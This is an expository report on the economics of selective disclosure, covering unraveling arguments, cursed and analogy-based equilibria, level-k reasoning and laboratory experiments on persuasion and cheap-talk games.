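# How true but selected information misleads people who do not ask what was left out

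## Why silence should count as bad news

In selective disclosure, one party holds information, says only true things about it, and chooses how much to say. Economists have studied this since the late 1970s, mostly between sellers and buyers, under names such as disclosure games and persuasion games. Their best-known result is that this choice should not help the seller, because a buyer who thinks it through will assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out. Many later studies examine whether real audiences reason this way.

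A column on the economic policy site VoxEU gives the example of a restaurant that has received a hygiene grade of B from the local health department. The owner can post the grade, lie about it and risk getting caught, or say nothing. Suppose the owner says nothing, in a city where most kitchens earn an A, and the window displays a menu, the opening hours and a friendly newspaper review, all accurate. A diner who doesn't think about the missing grade will wrongly assume the kitchen is typical, even though nobody has said anything untrue.

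The owner is the sender, who holds information and chooses what to show. The diner is the receiver, who sees what the sender shows and then judges or acts. In verifiable disclosure, the sender may withhold some or all of the information but cannot state anything false. This rule describes fairly well markets with truth-in-advertising laws and any setting where the receiver can easily check a claim.

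A sender can hold back information by concealment or by selection. The restaurant conceals its grade, and an attentive diner can see that the grade is missing. Selection leaves no visible gap, because the customer still sees a full page of evidence. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who displays a chart on which one model has the lower projected lifetime cost, fuel included. Every figure on such a chart may be right, and the salesman may still have picked it from a dozen possible charts because it favors the furnace he wants to sell.

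In both cases the receiver may adopt the face-value reading, which is the belief that would be correct if the items shown were the complete set or a random sample of it. The face-value reading of the furnace chart is that the model is cheap to own. A receiver who takes silence at face value treats it as uninformative and keeps believing what he or she believed before.

### The unraveling argument

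Suppose a product has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The sender knows the quality and can either prove it to the receiver or stay silent. The receiver then estimates the quality and wants to get it right, while the sender wants the estimate to be as high as possible. A sender who would gain nothing by disclosing stays silent.

A receiver who draws no conclusion from silence estimates 3, the average of the five possible values. Senders with a 4 or a 5 lose by that estimate, so they disclose. A sender with a 3 gets the same estimate either way and keeps quiet. But then silence comes only from senders with a 1, a 2 or a 3, whose average is 2. Once the receiver sees this and lowers the estimate to 2, the sender with a 3 does better by speaking. Only senders with a 1 or a 2 are now silent, so the estimate falls to 1.5, and the sender with a 2 speaks as well. The receiver who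 hears nothing then estimates 1, which is the estimate a sender with a 1 would also get by speaking.

In what economists call unraveling, every sender except the worst discloses, because the receiver assumes silence means the worst news. Both parties can work through this reasoning before anyone speaks, and a receiver who stops partway will think too highly of senders who stay silent.

The idea developed over a few years. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, started with sellers whose products are better than average in a market that pays everyone the average price. These sellers can leave the market or get a certificate, and Viscusi showed that certification "unravels from the top down". Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, applied the reasoning to company takeovers, and Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties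 and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalized it.

In Grossman's example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. The seller may print the exact number on the label, print something true but vague, or print nothing. If the label promises at least six apples, a careful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the label is blank, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Neither a vague label nor a blank one therefore helps the seller hide a low number. Grossman deliberately made it tempting to mislead buyers by assuming that the seller has no competitors and that customers never return or warn each other. Even so, buyers who reason this way push the seller into full disclosure.

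Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a proof that does not go step by step. A salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each, but may not misreport any. Since he could always reveal everything, he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would. In equilibrium, the buyer also understands the salesman's strategy, so buyers' opinions, averaged over all salesmen, match the true average quality. If no opinion is lower than the full truth would justify and the average is correct, no opinion can be higher either. Every salesman therefore ends up with the opinion that the full truth would have earned him.

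The proof needs a strict notion of equilibrium. Under the loosest one, each side only has to respond well to what the other actually does, so a buyer could decide to ignore all reports, and the salesman would then have no reason to make an informative one. Milgrom excludes this by requiring the buyer to use any report that arrives. This leaves a buyer whose attitude he describes as "extreme skepticism".

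If the argument holds in a given market, a law against lying is enough there, and a further law that compels disclosure adds nothing. Grossman wrote with that policy question in view. Whether the argument does hold depends on several assumptions:

- Disclosure costs the sender little or nothing.
- The receiver can verify what the sender discloses. A diamond's weight passes this test. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is Grossman's own example, does not, because nobody can say precisely what would make it false.
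- The receiver knows that the sender has the information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom goes further and lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".
- The receiver actually draws the inference, and the sender expects this.

The 1-to-5 example also assumes that every sender wants a higher estimate and that the receiver knows this. Otherwise, the receiver could not tell which news a silent sender would want to hide.

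### Why rational senders may still stay silent

Voluntary disclosure is common but far from complete. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, point to restaurants that posted hygiene grades only when forced to, universities that publicized only the rankings in which they did well, and grocery products that carried no nutritional information until the law required it. Silence can persist even when everyone reasons perfectly, if any of the other assumptions fails, so these examples do not show that customers fail to draw the inference.

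The simplest case is a cost of disclosure. If disclosure costs the sender 1.25 points in the example above and the receiver again starts with an estimate of 3, a sender with a 5 speaks because that nets 3.75. A sender with a 4 would net only 2.75 and stays silent at first. The silent senders now average 2.5, so the 4 speaks too, and the remaining senders average 2. A sender with a 3 would net 1.75 by speaking and gets 2 by staying silent, so no one else speaks. Three of the five types stay silent, and the receiver correctly estimates their average as 2. The cost can be a fee for an inspection or a certificate, or the future earnings a firm loses when its rivals learn what it knows.

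A subtler reason is that the sender may have nothing to show. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can detect any withholding. He suggested relaxing this assumption by making the number of facts the salesman has random and impossible to verify, but he did not pursue the idea. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines a similar uncertainty, in which a manager may or may not have received information and investors who hear nothing cannot tell which. The information is of a kind, such as a forecast of annual earnings, whose release would move the firm's share price without changing its future earnings, so fear of helping rivals could not explain a manager's reluctance to release it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops the model and shows that investors' uncertainty leads to partial disclosure in equilibrium.

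In the 1-to-5 example, bad senders can hide among those who have no proof if the audience can't tell the two apart. Suppose that only half of all senders hold proof of their quality. Out of ten senders, five have nothing to show, and their average quality is 3. The other five hold proof, one for each quality. If the 1 and the 2 among them stay silent, the silent group has seven members with a total quality of 18, so the audience should value a silent sender at 18/7, or about 2.57. At that value the 2 does better by staying silent and the 3 does better by speaking, so the process stops there.

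Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, set out the general condition that Jung and Kwon derived. Write q for the probability that the sender has the information, m for the average quality before anyone speaks, and γ for the cutoff, which is both the value of silence and the quality below which an informed sender hides. Then

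(1 − q)/q × (m − γ) = H(γ),

where H(γ) is the average amount by which quality falls short of γ, with qualities above γ counted as zero shortfall. Multiplied through by q, the equation is a balance. On one side stand the senders with nothing to show, whom the receiver underrates on average by m − γ. On the other stand the senders who hide, whom the receiver overrates. With q at one half, both sides of the equation come to 0.43 in the example. With q at nine tenths, the value of silence drops to 1.71 and only the 1 still hides. As q approaches 1 the shelter disappears and unraveling returns.

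The model has a side effect that also occurs in practice. A manager who is withholding mildly bad news may release it after investors learn of trouble from another source and begin to fear something worse. The late release helps the share price, but it also proves that the manager had been withholding the news.

In Dye's model, a sender has one piece of evidence or none, so any disclosure settles the matter, and senders who are more likely to have evidence disclose more of it. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) finds the opposite when the amount of evidence is itself unknown. In its model, each generation chooses which signals to pass on to the next, as parents might tell their children stories about how hard work pays off, and sometimes the message fails to get through. Somebody may have suppressed a run of bad stories between any two good ones, so each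 additional good story also suggests another hidden run. The more reliably messages get through, the longer those runs should be, and a merely decent story stops being worth telling. In the limit, people pass on only the most favorable signals, even though the listeners are fully rational and allow for this selection.

Jin and colleagues collect several more explanations for silence from the literature. A seller may avoid testing a product so that there is no result anyone could ask for. A firm with good news this year may withhold it because silence next year would then look worse, and a drug company may say nothing about health risks for fear of lawsuits. Since none of these explanations depends on receivers failing to draw inferences from a sender's silence, a count of silent senders cannot show on its own that receivers are naive in this way.

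### Measuring how far a receiver is misled

A better test is how far the receiver's belief lies above the belief that the sender's actual behavior warrants, and this report uses that measure from here on. Jin and colleagues use a version of it in their laboratory game, which has the same five equally likely numbers. They calculate the receiver's guess minus the true number the sender withheld, and they call the difference over-guessing. Averaged over many silent senders, over-guessing is the gap between what receivers think silence means and what it actually means in that population.

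Suppose that senders with a 1 or a 2 hide their numbers and all others disclose. The right estimate after silence is then 1.5. A receiver who estimates 2.5 is misled by one point. A receiver who follows the unraveling argument and estimates 1 is half a point too low, because senders with a 2 are hiding, whereas under the argument they would disclose. The right estimate therefore depends on how real senders behave, and it matches the theoretical equilibrium only where they play it.

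The measure also distinguishes being misled from being unlucky. In the market where half the senders have no proof, a receiver who takes silence to mean 2.57 overrates a hidden 1 by more than a point and a half, but underrates the senders who had nothing to show, so the average error is zero. This receiver understands correctly what silence means, but knows less than they would under full disclosure, which may well lead to worse purchases.

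The same comparison works for selection, where the natural mistake is to take the evidence at face value. If the furnace salesman chose his chart from twelve, the warranted belief is that of a customer who knows it was the most flattering of the twelve. In practice, it is hard to find out what the sender held back. An experimenter has every withheld number on file, but a researcher outside the laboratory has to recover the missing items some other way, for instance through a law that later forces their disclosure or from a register that recorded them before anyone knew how they would turn out.

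## Models of receivers who ignore why the sender is silent

The best-known model of a receiver who infers too little from silence grew out of research on auctions. When several companies bid for an oil lease of uncertain value, the winner is usually the one that overestimated its value the most. Winning therefore suggests that the lease is worth less than the winner estimated, and bidders who overlook this pay too much. In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) treat this "winner's curse" as one case of a general tendency to underestimate how much other people's actions depend on what those people know.

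In a cursed equilibrium, each player correctly predicts how often the others take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on the others' private information. The number χ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the mistaken belief that others would act the same way whatever they knew. At χ = 0 the player is fully rational, and at χ = 1 the player is fully cursed and sees no connection between the others' actions and their information.

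Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a used car priced at $1,000. Half the cars are lemons, worth nothing to anyone. The rest are worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. Buyer and seller simultaneously announce whether they want to trade. Only the owner of a lemon would accept $1,000, so a rational buyer refuses. A fully cursed buyer knows that half of all sellers accept but thinks their decision has nothing to do with the car's quality, so he expects the car to be worth $1,500 on average. A partly cursed buyer, whose degree of cursedness is χ, expects it to be worth 1,500 × χ dollars. A buyer with χ above two thirds therefore agrees to trade, and can only get a lemon.

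The definition leads to a simple rule for beliefs. After seeing an action, a cursed player believes a weighted average of the prior, which is what he or she believed beforehand, and what a rational player would now believe. Applied to silence, the rule is

belief after silence = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × correct belief after silence,

where the correct belief takes account of which senders actually stay silent.

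### A worked example

In a variant of the 1-to-5 example, quality can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Senders with quality below some cutoff t stay silent, and the others disclose.

The silent senders then have an average quality of t/2, which is the correct estimate after silence. The prior average is 1/2, so a receiver with cursedness χ estimates χ/2 + (1 − χ)t/2. A sender exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by speaking and by staying silent, so

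t = χ/2 + (1 − χ)t/2, which gives t = χ/(1 + χ).

| Cursedness χ | Cutoff t | Overestimate after silence, t/2 | Expected squared error, as a share of prior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1/5 | 1/10 | about 3% |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | about 15% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 50% |

The receiver values silence at t, but silent senders are worth t/2 on average, so the receiver overestimates them by an average of t/2. Integrating (t − q)² over hidden qualities q from 0 to t gives an expected squared error of t³/3. A receiver who learned nothing from any sender would have an expected squared error of 1/12, the prior variance. Even a fully cursed receiver avoids half of that error, because the better half of senders still disclose.

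The error grows with the cube of the cutoff, so mild cursedness does little harm. Three quarters of the error, t³/4, comes from the overestimate. The remaining t³/12 comes from missing information and would remain even if the receiver interpreted the silence correctly.

### One half-naive receiver or two kinds of people

The number χ can also describe a crowd in which a share χ ignores silence completely and everyone else interprets it correctly. After silence, the naive members estimate 1/2 and the rational members estimate t/2, so the crowd's average estimate is again χ/2 + (1 − χ)t/2. If the sender cares only about that average, as a seller might when the price follows average opinion, the cutoff and the average overestimate are the same as before. A researcher who sees only what senders do cannot tell the two cases apart.

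With χ = 0.5, receivers are harmed more when half the crowd is naive and half is rational than when everyone is half-cursed. The naive half overrates a silent sender by 1/3, and the rational half gets the average right. Because squaring gives extra weight to large mistakes, this crowd's expected squared error is about 26% of the prior variance, against 15% for the half-cursed crowd.

Senders can also behave differently in the two cases if they care about something other than the average estimate. Suppose a seller makes a sale to every buyer whose estimate reaches 0.4, and sellers whose product quality is below 0.4 stay silent. In the mixed crowd, the naive half estimates 0.5 and buys. If all buyers are half-cursed, they all estimate 0.35 and nobody buys. When Jin and colleagues fitted a degree of naivety to each of their laboratory subjects, most came out close to one extreme or the other,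 which suggests that the mixed crowd describes that group better.

### When the receiver also doubts the proof

The worked example assumes that a receiver who sees proof that quality is 0.8 believes it is 0.8. Cursed equilibrium does not guarantee this, because its rule for beliefs applies to every action the sender takes, including disclosure. Taken literally, the rule has a half-cursed receiver average the proven 0.8 with the prior mean of 0.5 and estimate 0.65, as if any sender could have produced the same proof.

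This would bring unraveling back. Proof of quality q would earn the sender χ/2 + (1 − χ)q, and silence would earn χ/2 + (1 − χ)t/2. The χ/2 terms cancel, so for any χ below 1 a sender speaks whenever q is above the average quality of the silent senders, just as with a rational receiver. The receiver's only error is then to partly ignore the proof. At χ = 0.5 the resulting loss is 25% of the prior variance, compared with 15% in the worked example. Such a model therefore predicts concealment only if receivers interpret proven facts better than they interpret silence.

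Eyster and Rabin limit their definition to games in which a player's available actions do not depend on what the player knows. Verifiable disclosure breaks this condition because only a sender with a quality of 0.8 can prove that quality. They still apply the idea to an election in which candidates reveal or conceal past indiscretions and future plans. If voters were rational, unraveling would lead every candidate to reveal. Cursed voters may think that good candidates also keep quiet, which lets a candidate with moderately bad news say nothing. Eyster and Rabin report that data from a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey support this prediction.

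One way to justify such a result is to separate the decision to disclose from the content of the disclosure. Every sender can decide whether to speak, and the receiver may misjudge what that decision reveals. Once the sender speaks, the receiver sees the disclosed fact directly and has nothing left to infer. The worked example relies on this separation, which is an extra assumption the modeler has to add.

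### Long silences and silences the receiver has seen

The original concept is also limited because it treats players as if they all settled their complete plans at the start. In *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023) instead let beliefs change stage by stage. After each stage, the receiver's new belief is χ times the belief held at the start of that stage plus (1 − χ) times the correct update of that belief. With only one stage, the two concepts give the same result.

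The difference matters when silence lasts a long time. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Each quarter, the seller of a good product publishes proof of it with probability one half, and the seller of a bad product has no proof to publish. After three silent quarters, a rational buyer puts the chance of a good product at 1/9, or 11%. Under the original concept, a half-cursed buyer averages this with the starting belief of 50% and arrives at 31%. Under the stage-by-stage version, the same buyer's belief falls to 42%, then 34%, then 27%. If the silence continues, the belief never falls below 25% under the original concept but gradually approaches zero under the stage-by-stage version. The newer concept therefore describes a buyer who learns slowly rather than one who stays fooled, except at χ = 1, where the buyer learns nothing under either concept.

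The problem with proven facts remains. Fong and colleagues also assume that the available actions do not depend on private information, and in their model a player with χ above zero never completely rules out anything that seemed possible at the start. But valid proof that quality is 0.8 should rule out every other quality at once.

*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) changes which inferences people get wrong. Its players learn correctly from events they have observed, but overlook what they could learn from events they have to imagine. The paper illustrates this with a bet with three equally likely states. The bet pays the first player 3 in the first state, 1 in the second and −3 in the third, and pays the second player the opposite amount. The first player knows only whether the state is the third one, and the second player knows only whether it is the first.

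The first player accepts in states one and two. A second player who has ruled out state one should infer from the first player's acceptance that the state is two, where the second player loses 1. If both decide at the same time, a fully cursed second player thinks the first is as likely to accept in state three as in state two, expects to win 3 as often as lose 1, and takes the bet. Cohen and Li's concept gives the same prediction here. But if the second player sees the first accept before deciding, then under their concept the second player works out the state and declines. The original concept predicts a bet in both versions, and so does the stage-by-stage version when χ is at least one half. Eyster and Rabin had suspected that people would be less cursed about actions they observe.

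In Cohen and Li's model, a diner who sees no hygiene grade in a restaurant's window draws the right conclusion, because the diner has observed the owner's silence. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023) explain in *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* that Cohen and Li's players make mistakes only about other people's simultaneous or future actions. Taken literally, this shifts the error to the sender, who would underestimate how much the receiver's estimate will depend on whether the sender speaks. In the laboratory game of Jin and colleagues, receivers learn that the sender has stayed silent before they guess, and they still guess too high, which counts against this model in that setting. The model suits receivers who commit in advance, such as an investor who places a standing order to buy shares before knowing whether the firm will publish its results.

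Cohen and Li also remove an oddity of Eyster and Rabin's original model, in which people can be cursed only about information that chance has assigned to someone. If a manufacturer chose the product's quality and the seller then learned it, a cursed buyer in that model would draw the right conclusion from the seller's silence, even though the buyer faces the same problem as when chance determines quality. Eyster and Rabin acknowledged that this was psychologically wrong.

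### Knowing only how senders behave on average

Cursed beliefs could arise from experience. Eyster and Rabin imagine bidders who can look up many past bids but never find out what the earlier bidders knew. Such people would know how others behave but not why, which fits full cursedness. Eyster and Rabin doubt that a similar explanation exists for values of χ between 0 and 1.

Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium (2005) is built on experience of this kind. A player groups situations into "analogy classes" and knows only how others behave on average within each class. Jehiel and Frédéric Koessler later extended the idea to games with private information. *The Partially Cursed and the Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* (Miettinen, 2009) describes the learning behind the equilibrium. After each round, the player sees what the others did and which class the situation belonged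 to, but not the exact situation. The player then adopts the simplest theory that fits, which is that others behave the same way throughout a class.

In the uniform example, a receiver who puts all qualities into a single class knows only what share of senders stay silent overall. The receiver therefore treats silence as equally likely at every quality and estimates 1/2, as under full cursedness. In general, the two models give the same result when a player's classes distinguish only what the player already knows when deciding.

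The result changes with finer classes, for example if receivers learn after each purchase whether the product was in the upper or lower half of the range. They then learn from experience that silence occurs only in the lower half. They see no differences within that half, so they estimate 1/4 after silence, and every sender above 1/4 discloses. A cursed receiver with χ = 1/3 would produce the same cutoff but would still give some weight to every quality up to 1, whereas the receiver in the analogy model has ruled out the upper half. With ten equal classes, the cutoff drops to 1/20. The analogy model therefore predicts that more detailed feedback after purchase will reduce concealment, while in cursed equilibrium χ is given and has no link to feedback.

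Miettinen shows that partial cursedness is also a special case of the analogy model, though some analogy-based equilibria, including the one with two classes, are not cursed equilibria. Partial cursedness arises when the receiver's records identify the sender's true type in a share 1 − χ of past cases and group the types together in the rest, and the receiver decides without knowing which kind of record applies to the current case. A receiver who knew would be entirely right in some cases and fully cursed in others, much like the mixed crowd described above.

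The drawback of this flexibility is that the modeler must decide which situations people group together, and the predictions depend on that choice. Eyster and Rabin raise this point in favor of their own single-number model but do not consider it a strong objection, since economists routinely make similar choices about what the players in a game know.

Both cursed equilibrium and the analogy model, in the forms described here, give the receiver a correct starting belief about average quality. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) point out in *Everyday econometricians* that these static models cannot describe people who learn only from projects that somebody chose to carry out. The same is true of disclosure. A receiver who has only learned the quality of disclosed products, and who assumes that undisclosed ones are similar, would estimate (1 + t)/2 after silence. Because this estimate is above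 the cutoff t, more senders would stay silent, which would raise the average quality of disclosed products and so raise the estimate again. Unraveling would then run in reverse, with more and more senders staying silent.

### Receivers who do not notice

Jin and colleagues describe a 2003 accounting model by Hirshleifer and Teoh in which receivers can be naive about information that a firm withholds, failing to notice that it is missing, and inattentive to information that the firm discloses.

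In the uniform example, suppose that half the audience ignores silence, a quarter misses whatever the sender discloses, and people who do either keep estimating 1/2. The sender again cares about the average estimate. For a sender at the cutoff t, that average is 1/8 + 3t/4 after disclosure and 1/4 + t/4 after silence, so t = 1/4. If everyone noticed disclosures, the cutoff would be 1/3. Senders of mediocre quality disclose more readily because part of the audience will miss the unflattering number and keep assuming the product is average. If the audience is as inattentive to disclosures as it is to silence, everyone discloses, as happened when the half-cursed receiver doubted the proof.

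Inattention also produces errors in both directions. A receiver who misses disclosures underrates the best products, whereas the receiver in the worked example overrates silent senders and judges all others correctly. The remedies also differ. A large blank space labeled "hygiene grade" should help a diner who had not noticed that the grade was missing, but would do little for a cursed diner who had noticed and inferred nothing from it.

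### Whether χ is a trait or a fitted number

If χ measures something stable about a person, a value estimated in one game should predict what the same person does in another. Eyster and Rabin propose this as an eventual test of their model, but their own estimates vary a good deal. In auction experiments by Kagel and Levin, χ averages between about 0.4 and 0.65 in groups of four to seven bidders, but 1.63 in groups of three, which is above the model's maximum. In a jury experiment that required a unanimous vote to convict, the estimate is 0.32 for juries of six. For juries of three it is −0.17, which is below the minimum.

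Some of this variation probably reflects other mistakes. Bidders also pay too much in auctions where each knows exactly what the prize is worth to him or her, and cursedness has no role in those auctions. An estimate of χ that does not allow for this tendency will include its effect. Even so, any value of χ between 0 and 0.6 fits better than full rationality in every experiment that Eyster and Rabin analyze, except for one condition. This is good evidence that people underuse the information in other people's actions, but weak evidence for any particular value of χ.

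Barron and colleagues had people make investment decisions using results from earlier investors, and the data covered only projects in which somebody had invested. Most participants were at least partly naive about this selection, but less so when the process that generated the data was simpler. Naivety also depends on a person's role, since Jin and colleagues found that subjects who were naive as receivers chose shrewdly as senders.

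For these reasons, χ is better treated as a summary of how people behaved in a particular task than as a personality trait. Setting it to 1 everywhere is convenient but probably too extreme. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) assumes a receiver who makes no correction for selection, but notes that the experiments support too little skepticism rather than none.

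## Models of receivers who reason only a few steps

Level-k models, which began with experiments by Nagel (1995) and by Stahl and Wilson (1995), describe people who stop partway through a chain of reasoning such as the unraveling argument. The modeler assumes some simple behavior for a level-0 player. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. In both models people reason correctly, but from a mistaken belief about how many steps others reason.

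In the 1-to-5 example, suppose that a level-0 sender stays silent at random, whatever the number. A level-0 receiver believes any number the sender proves and takes silence to mean 3, the average. The higher levels then follow:

| Level | Guess after silence, as receiver | Numbers withheld, as sender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | any, at random |
| 1 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
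| 4 | 1.5 | 1 and 2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

Senders and receivers each change their behavior only at every second level of reasoning, because a receiver has no reason to lower their guess until the sender they imagine discloses more.

Li and Schipper (2020) note in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games* that in most earlier experiments of this kind, the majority of players fit level 1 or 2 and few reach level 4. If everyone in the example is at level 1 or 2, senders withhold 1, 2 and 3, so silent senders are worth 2 on average. Level-1 receivers overrate them by one point, and level-2 receivers value them correctly. A level-4 receiver in the same group would guess 1.5, half a point too low. Cursed receivers never guess too low, because their estimate always lies between the correct one and the prior average.

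In the cognitive hierarchy model, skepticism grows more slowly. Suppose a receiver thinks that half of all senders choose at random, with equal odds, whether to stay silent, and that the other half withhold 1, 2 and 3. After silence, this receiver guesses about 2.45, while the level-2 receiver in the table guesses 2. Even if the second group reasoned perfectly, the guess would fall only to 2.33. Because silence might come from a random sender, the receiver judges it less harshly, much as receivers in Dye's model allow for senders who have no proof. If no senders are silent at random, the receiver is wrong to make this allowance.

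### The choice of level 0

These results depend heavily on where the reasoning starts. If a level-0 sender instead withholds every number up to 3, a level-1 receiver guesses 2. The same guess counted as level 2 or 3 in the table.

Li and Schipper point out that if a level-0 seller honestly discloses everything, unraveling occurs at level 1. They consider honest disclosure perhaps the most natural starting point for these games, but also the least interesting. It also causes a problem in the 1-to-5 example, because a level-0 sender who always discloses is never silent. A level-1 receiver who encounters silence then has no level-0 behavior to respond to, so the modeler has to add another assumption.

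A level is therefore a count of steps from an assumed start. Two studies that report different levels may disagree only about level 0.

### When the sender can also lie

Most level-k work on communication concerns cheap talk, in which the sender can claim anything without penalty and the receiver cannot check the claim. In these models, level 0 is usually a sender who tells the truth or a receiver who believes everything.

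Suppose the sender wants the receiver to guess one point above the true number. If the receiver believes whatever the sender claims, a sender with a 2 claims 3. A receiver who expects this subtracts one, so a sender who expects the subtraction claims 4. Since the scale ends at 5, more senders claim 5 at each step. At the first step only those with a 4 or a 5 do so, and at the next step those with a 3 do too. The claims therefore carry less information after each step, but some remains if a player stops reasoning early.

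Limited reasoning therefore loses information when claims are verifiable, because full reasoning would reveal everything. In standard models of cheap talk with a biased sender, however, it preserves some of the information that full reasoning would lose.

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) studies lies told to an audience that includes both rational and less rational players. It starts from the Allies' decision to feint at Calais and attack Normandy on D-Day. If everyone were rational, and everyone knew it, the defender would ignore an announcement of the target that didn't itself affect either side's payoffs.

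In a simplified version with two equally valuable targets, 70% of possible defenders believe the announcement and 30% are rational. An attacker who announces Calais and lands in Normandy succeeds against the believers. Rational defenders foresee the lie and guard Normandy, but they are too few to change the attacker's plan. If 70% are rational instead, the same plan fails 70% of the time. The attacker then has to be unpredictable, so that the announcement no longer reveals the landing site. The rational majority thus unintentionally protects the believers, who now guard the wrong place only half the time.

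A lie that can vary in size produces a different result. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider a sender, such as a stock analyst, who cares about the average response of an audience. The true value is x, and the analyst wants the average estimate to be x + b. A share α of the audience believes the message literally, and the rest are rational. In equilibrium the analyst reports

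m = x + b/α.

Rational investors know the rule, so they subtract b/α from m and recover x exactly. Naive investors, who make up a fraction α of the total, believe m, which equals x + b/α. The average estimate is (1 − α)x + α(x + b/α) = x + b, which is what the analyst wanted.

If b is $1 and half the audience is naive, the analyst exaggerates by $2. If only a tenth is naive, the exaggeration is $10, because each naive investor's estimate has to move further to shift the average by the same amount. The average squared error across the whole audience is b²/α, so it rises as naive investors become rarer. With verifiable disclosure, by contrast, fewer naive receivers in the uniform example mean a lower cutoff and less concealment, and withholding information cannot raise a naive receiver's estimate above the prior average.

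The formula holds only if reports have no upper limit. If there is a maximum, an equilibrium can fully reveal the truth only up to some threshold below it. When the sender thinks a single receiver might be naive, an exaggeration large enough to offset a rational receiver's discount risks making a naive one overshoot even the sender's own target. This risk limits the exaggeration even if the receiver is actually rational. In a companion model, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found that possible naivety inflates the language and biases the decision, but makes the information more precise than it would be among fully rational players.

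Kartik and colleagues count something as deception only if it induces a false belief. They exclude cases where someone withholds information and leaves another person with an imprecise but not incorrect belief, as in a poker bluff. This fairly describes a rational receiver, who is right about silence on average, but not the level-1 receiver, whose guess of 3 is systematically too high even though the sender has said nothing false.

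### Experiments with messages that may be false

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had subjects play cheap-talk games in the laboratory. Senders revealed more about the true state, and receivers relied more on their messages, than even the most informative equilibrium predicts. Average payoffs, however, were very close to those predicted by that equilibrium. Cai and Wang analyzed the choices by sorting subjects into behavioral types and by using a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when those mistakes would reduce their payoffs more.

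Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) ran a similar game with five states and senders who had a reason to exaggerate, and recorded senders' eye movements and pupil size. Senders looked at the payoffs in a pattern that fits level-k reasoning, and their pupils widened more when a message was further from the truth. These measurements are useful because a message alone can fit several kinds of reasoning. Jin and colleagues later used much of this design in their disclosure game, including similar payoffs and the opening words "The number I received is", but made it impossible to lie.

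Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment in Taiwan and added a version with only three states. They again found overcommunication, but in the three-state game, behavior was closer to equilibrium and they classified more senders as level 2.

Limited reasoning and an aversion to lying could each explain why senders are so truthful. To separate these explanations, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, used both strategic and non-strategic communication and had teams make the decisions. The vast majority of truthful messages in the strategic game were best responses to what senders believed about receivers, which favors limited reasoning over an aversion to lying.

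### An experiment with verifiable messages

Li and Schipper studied verifiable disclosure with 372 participants at the University of California, Davis. A seller learned the quality of a good and sent the buyer a list of possible qualities that had to include the true one. With four quality levels, a seller whose good had quality 2 could send "2", "2 or 3", or all four numbers. The more units the buyer bought, the more the seller earned, but the buyer did best by buying the number of units equal to the quality. Partners and roles changed at random over 30 rounds. Half the participants faced four quality levels throughout, and the other half faced two for 15 rounds and then four.

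Li and Schipper avoided choosing a level 0 by counting levels by elimination. At each level, a player drops every plan that could not be best for someone who considers all of the other side's remaining plans possible. That caution makes buyers skeptical of vague messages. When quality can be 2 or 3, a first-level buyer buys exactly what the seller proves, so a second-level seller with a 3 proves it. A third-level buyer therefore takes "2 or 3" to mean 2. With four possible qualities, buyers need seven levels.

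A round counted as unraveled if the true quality was the lowest number in the message and the buyer bought that many units. Random choices would produce this outcome 11.7% of the time with four qualities and 18.75% with two.

| Group | Unraveled, rounds 1–15 | Unraveled, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Four qualities throughout | 67.8% | 83.6% |
| Two qualities, then four | 73.1% | 68.9% |

In the four-quality treatment, 62% of participants as buyers but only 15% as sellers acted consistently with the highest level in at least 26 of the 30 rounds. These figures probably overstate how deeply people reasoned, since Li and Schipper credit each choice with the highest level that fits it. A buyer who sees proof of a 4 and buys four units fits level seven, though level one would be enough. A buyer who follows the rule of thumb "assume the worst" without working out why also fits level seven.

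The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that people reason in steps. Buyers made the predicted purchase up to 99% of the time after precise messages, but only 59% of the time after the vaguest one. Sellers sent the predicted message more often when quality was higher, from 35% of the time at the lowest quality to 88% at the highest. The 35% is partly an artifact, because a seller with a 1 had to list all four qualities to count as correct, though a skeptical buyer would respond the same way to any message that included a 1.

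### Levels compared with cursedness

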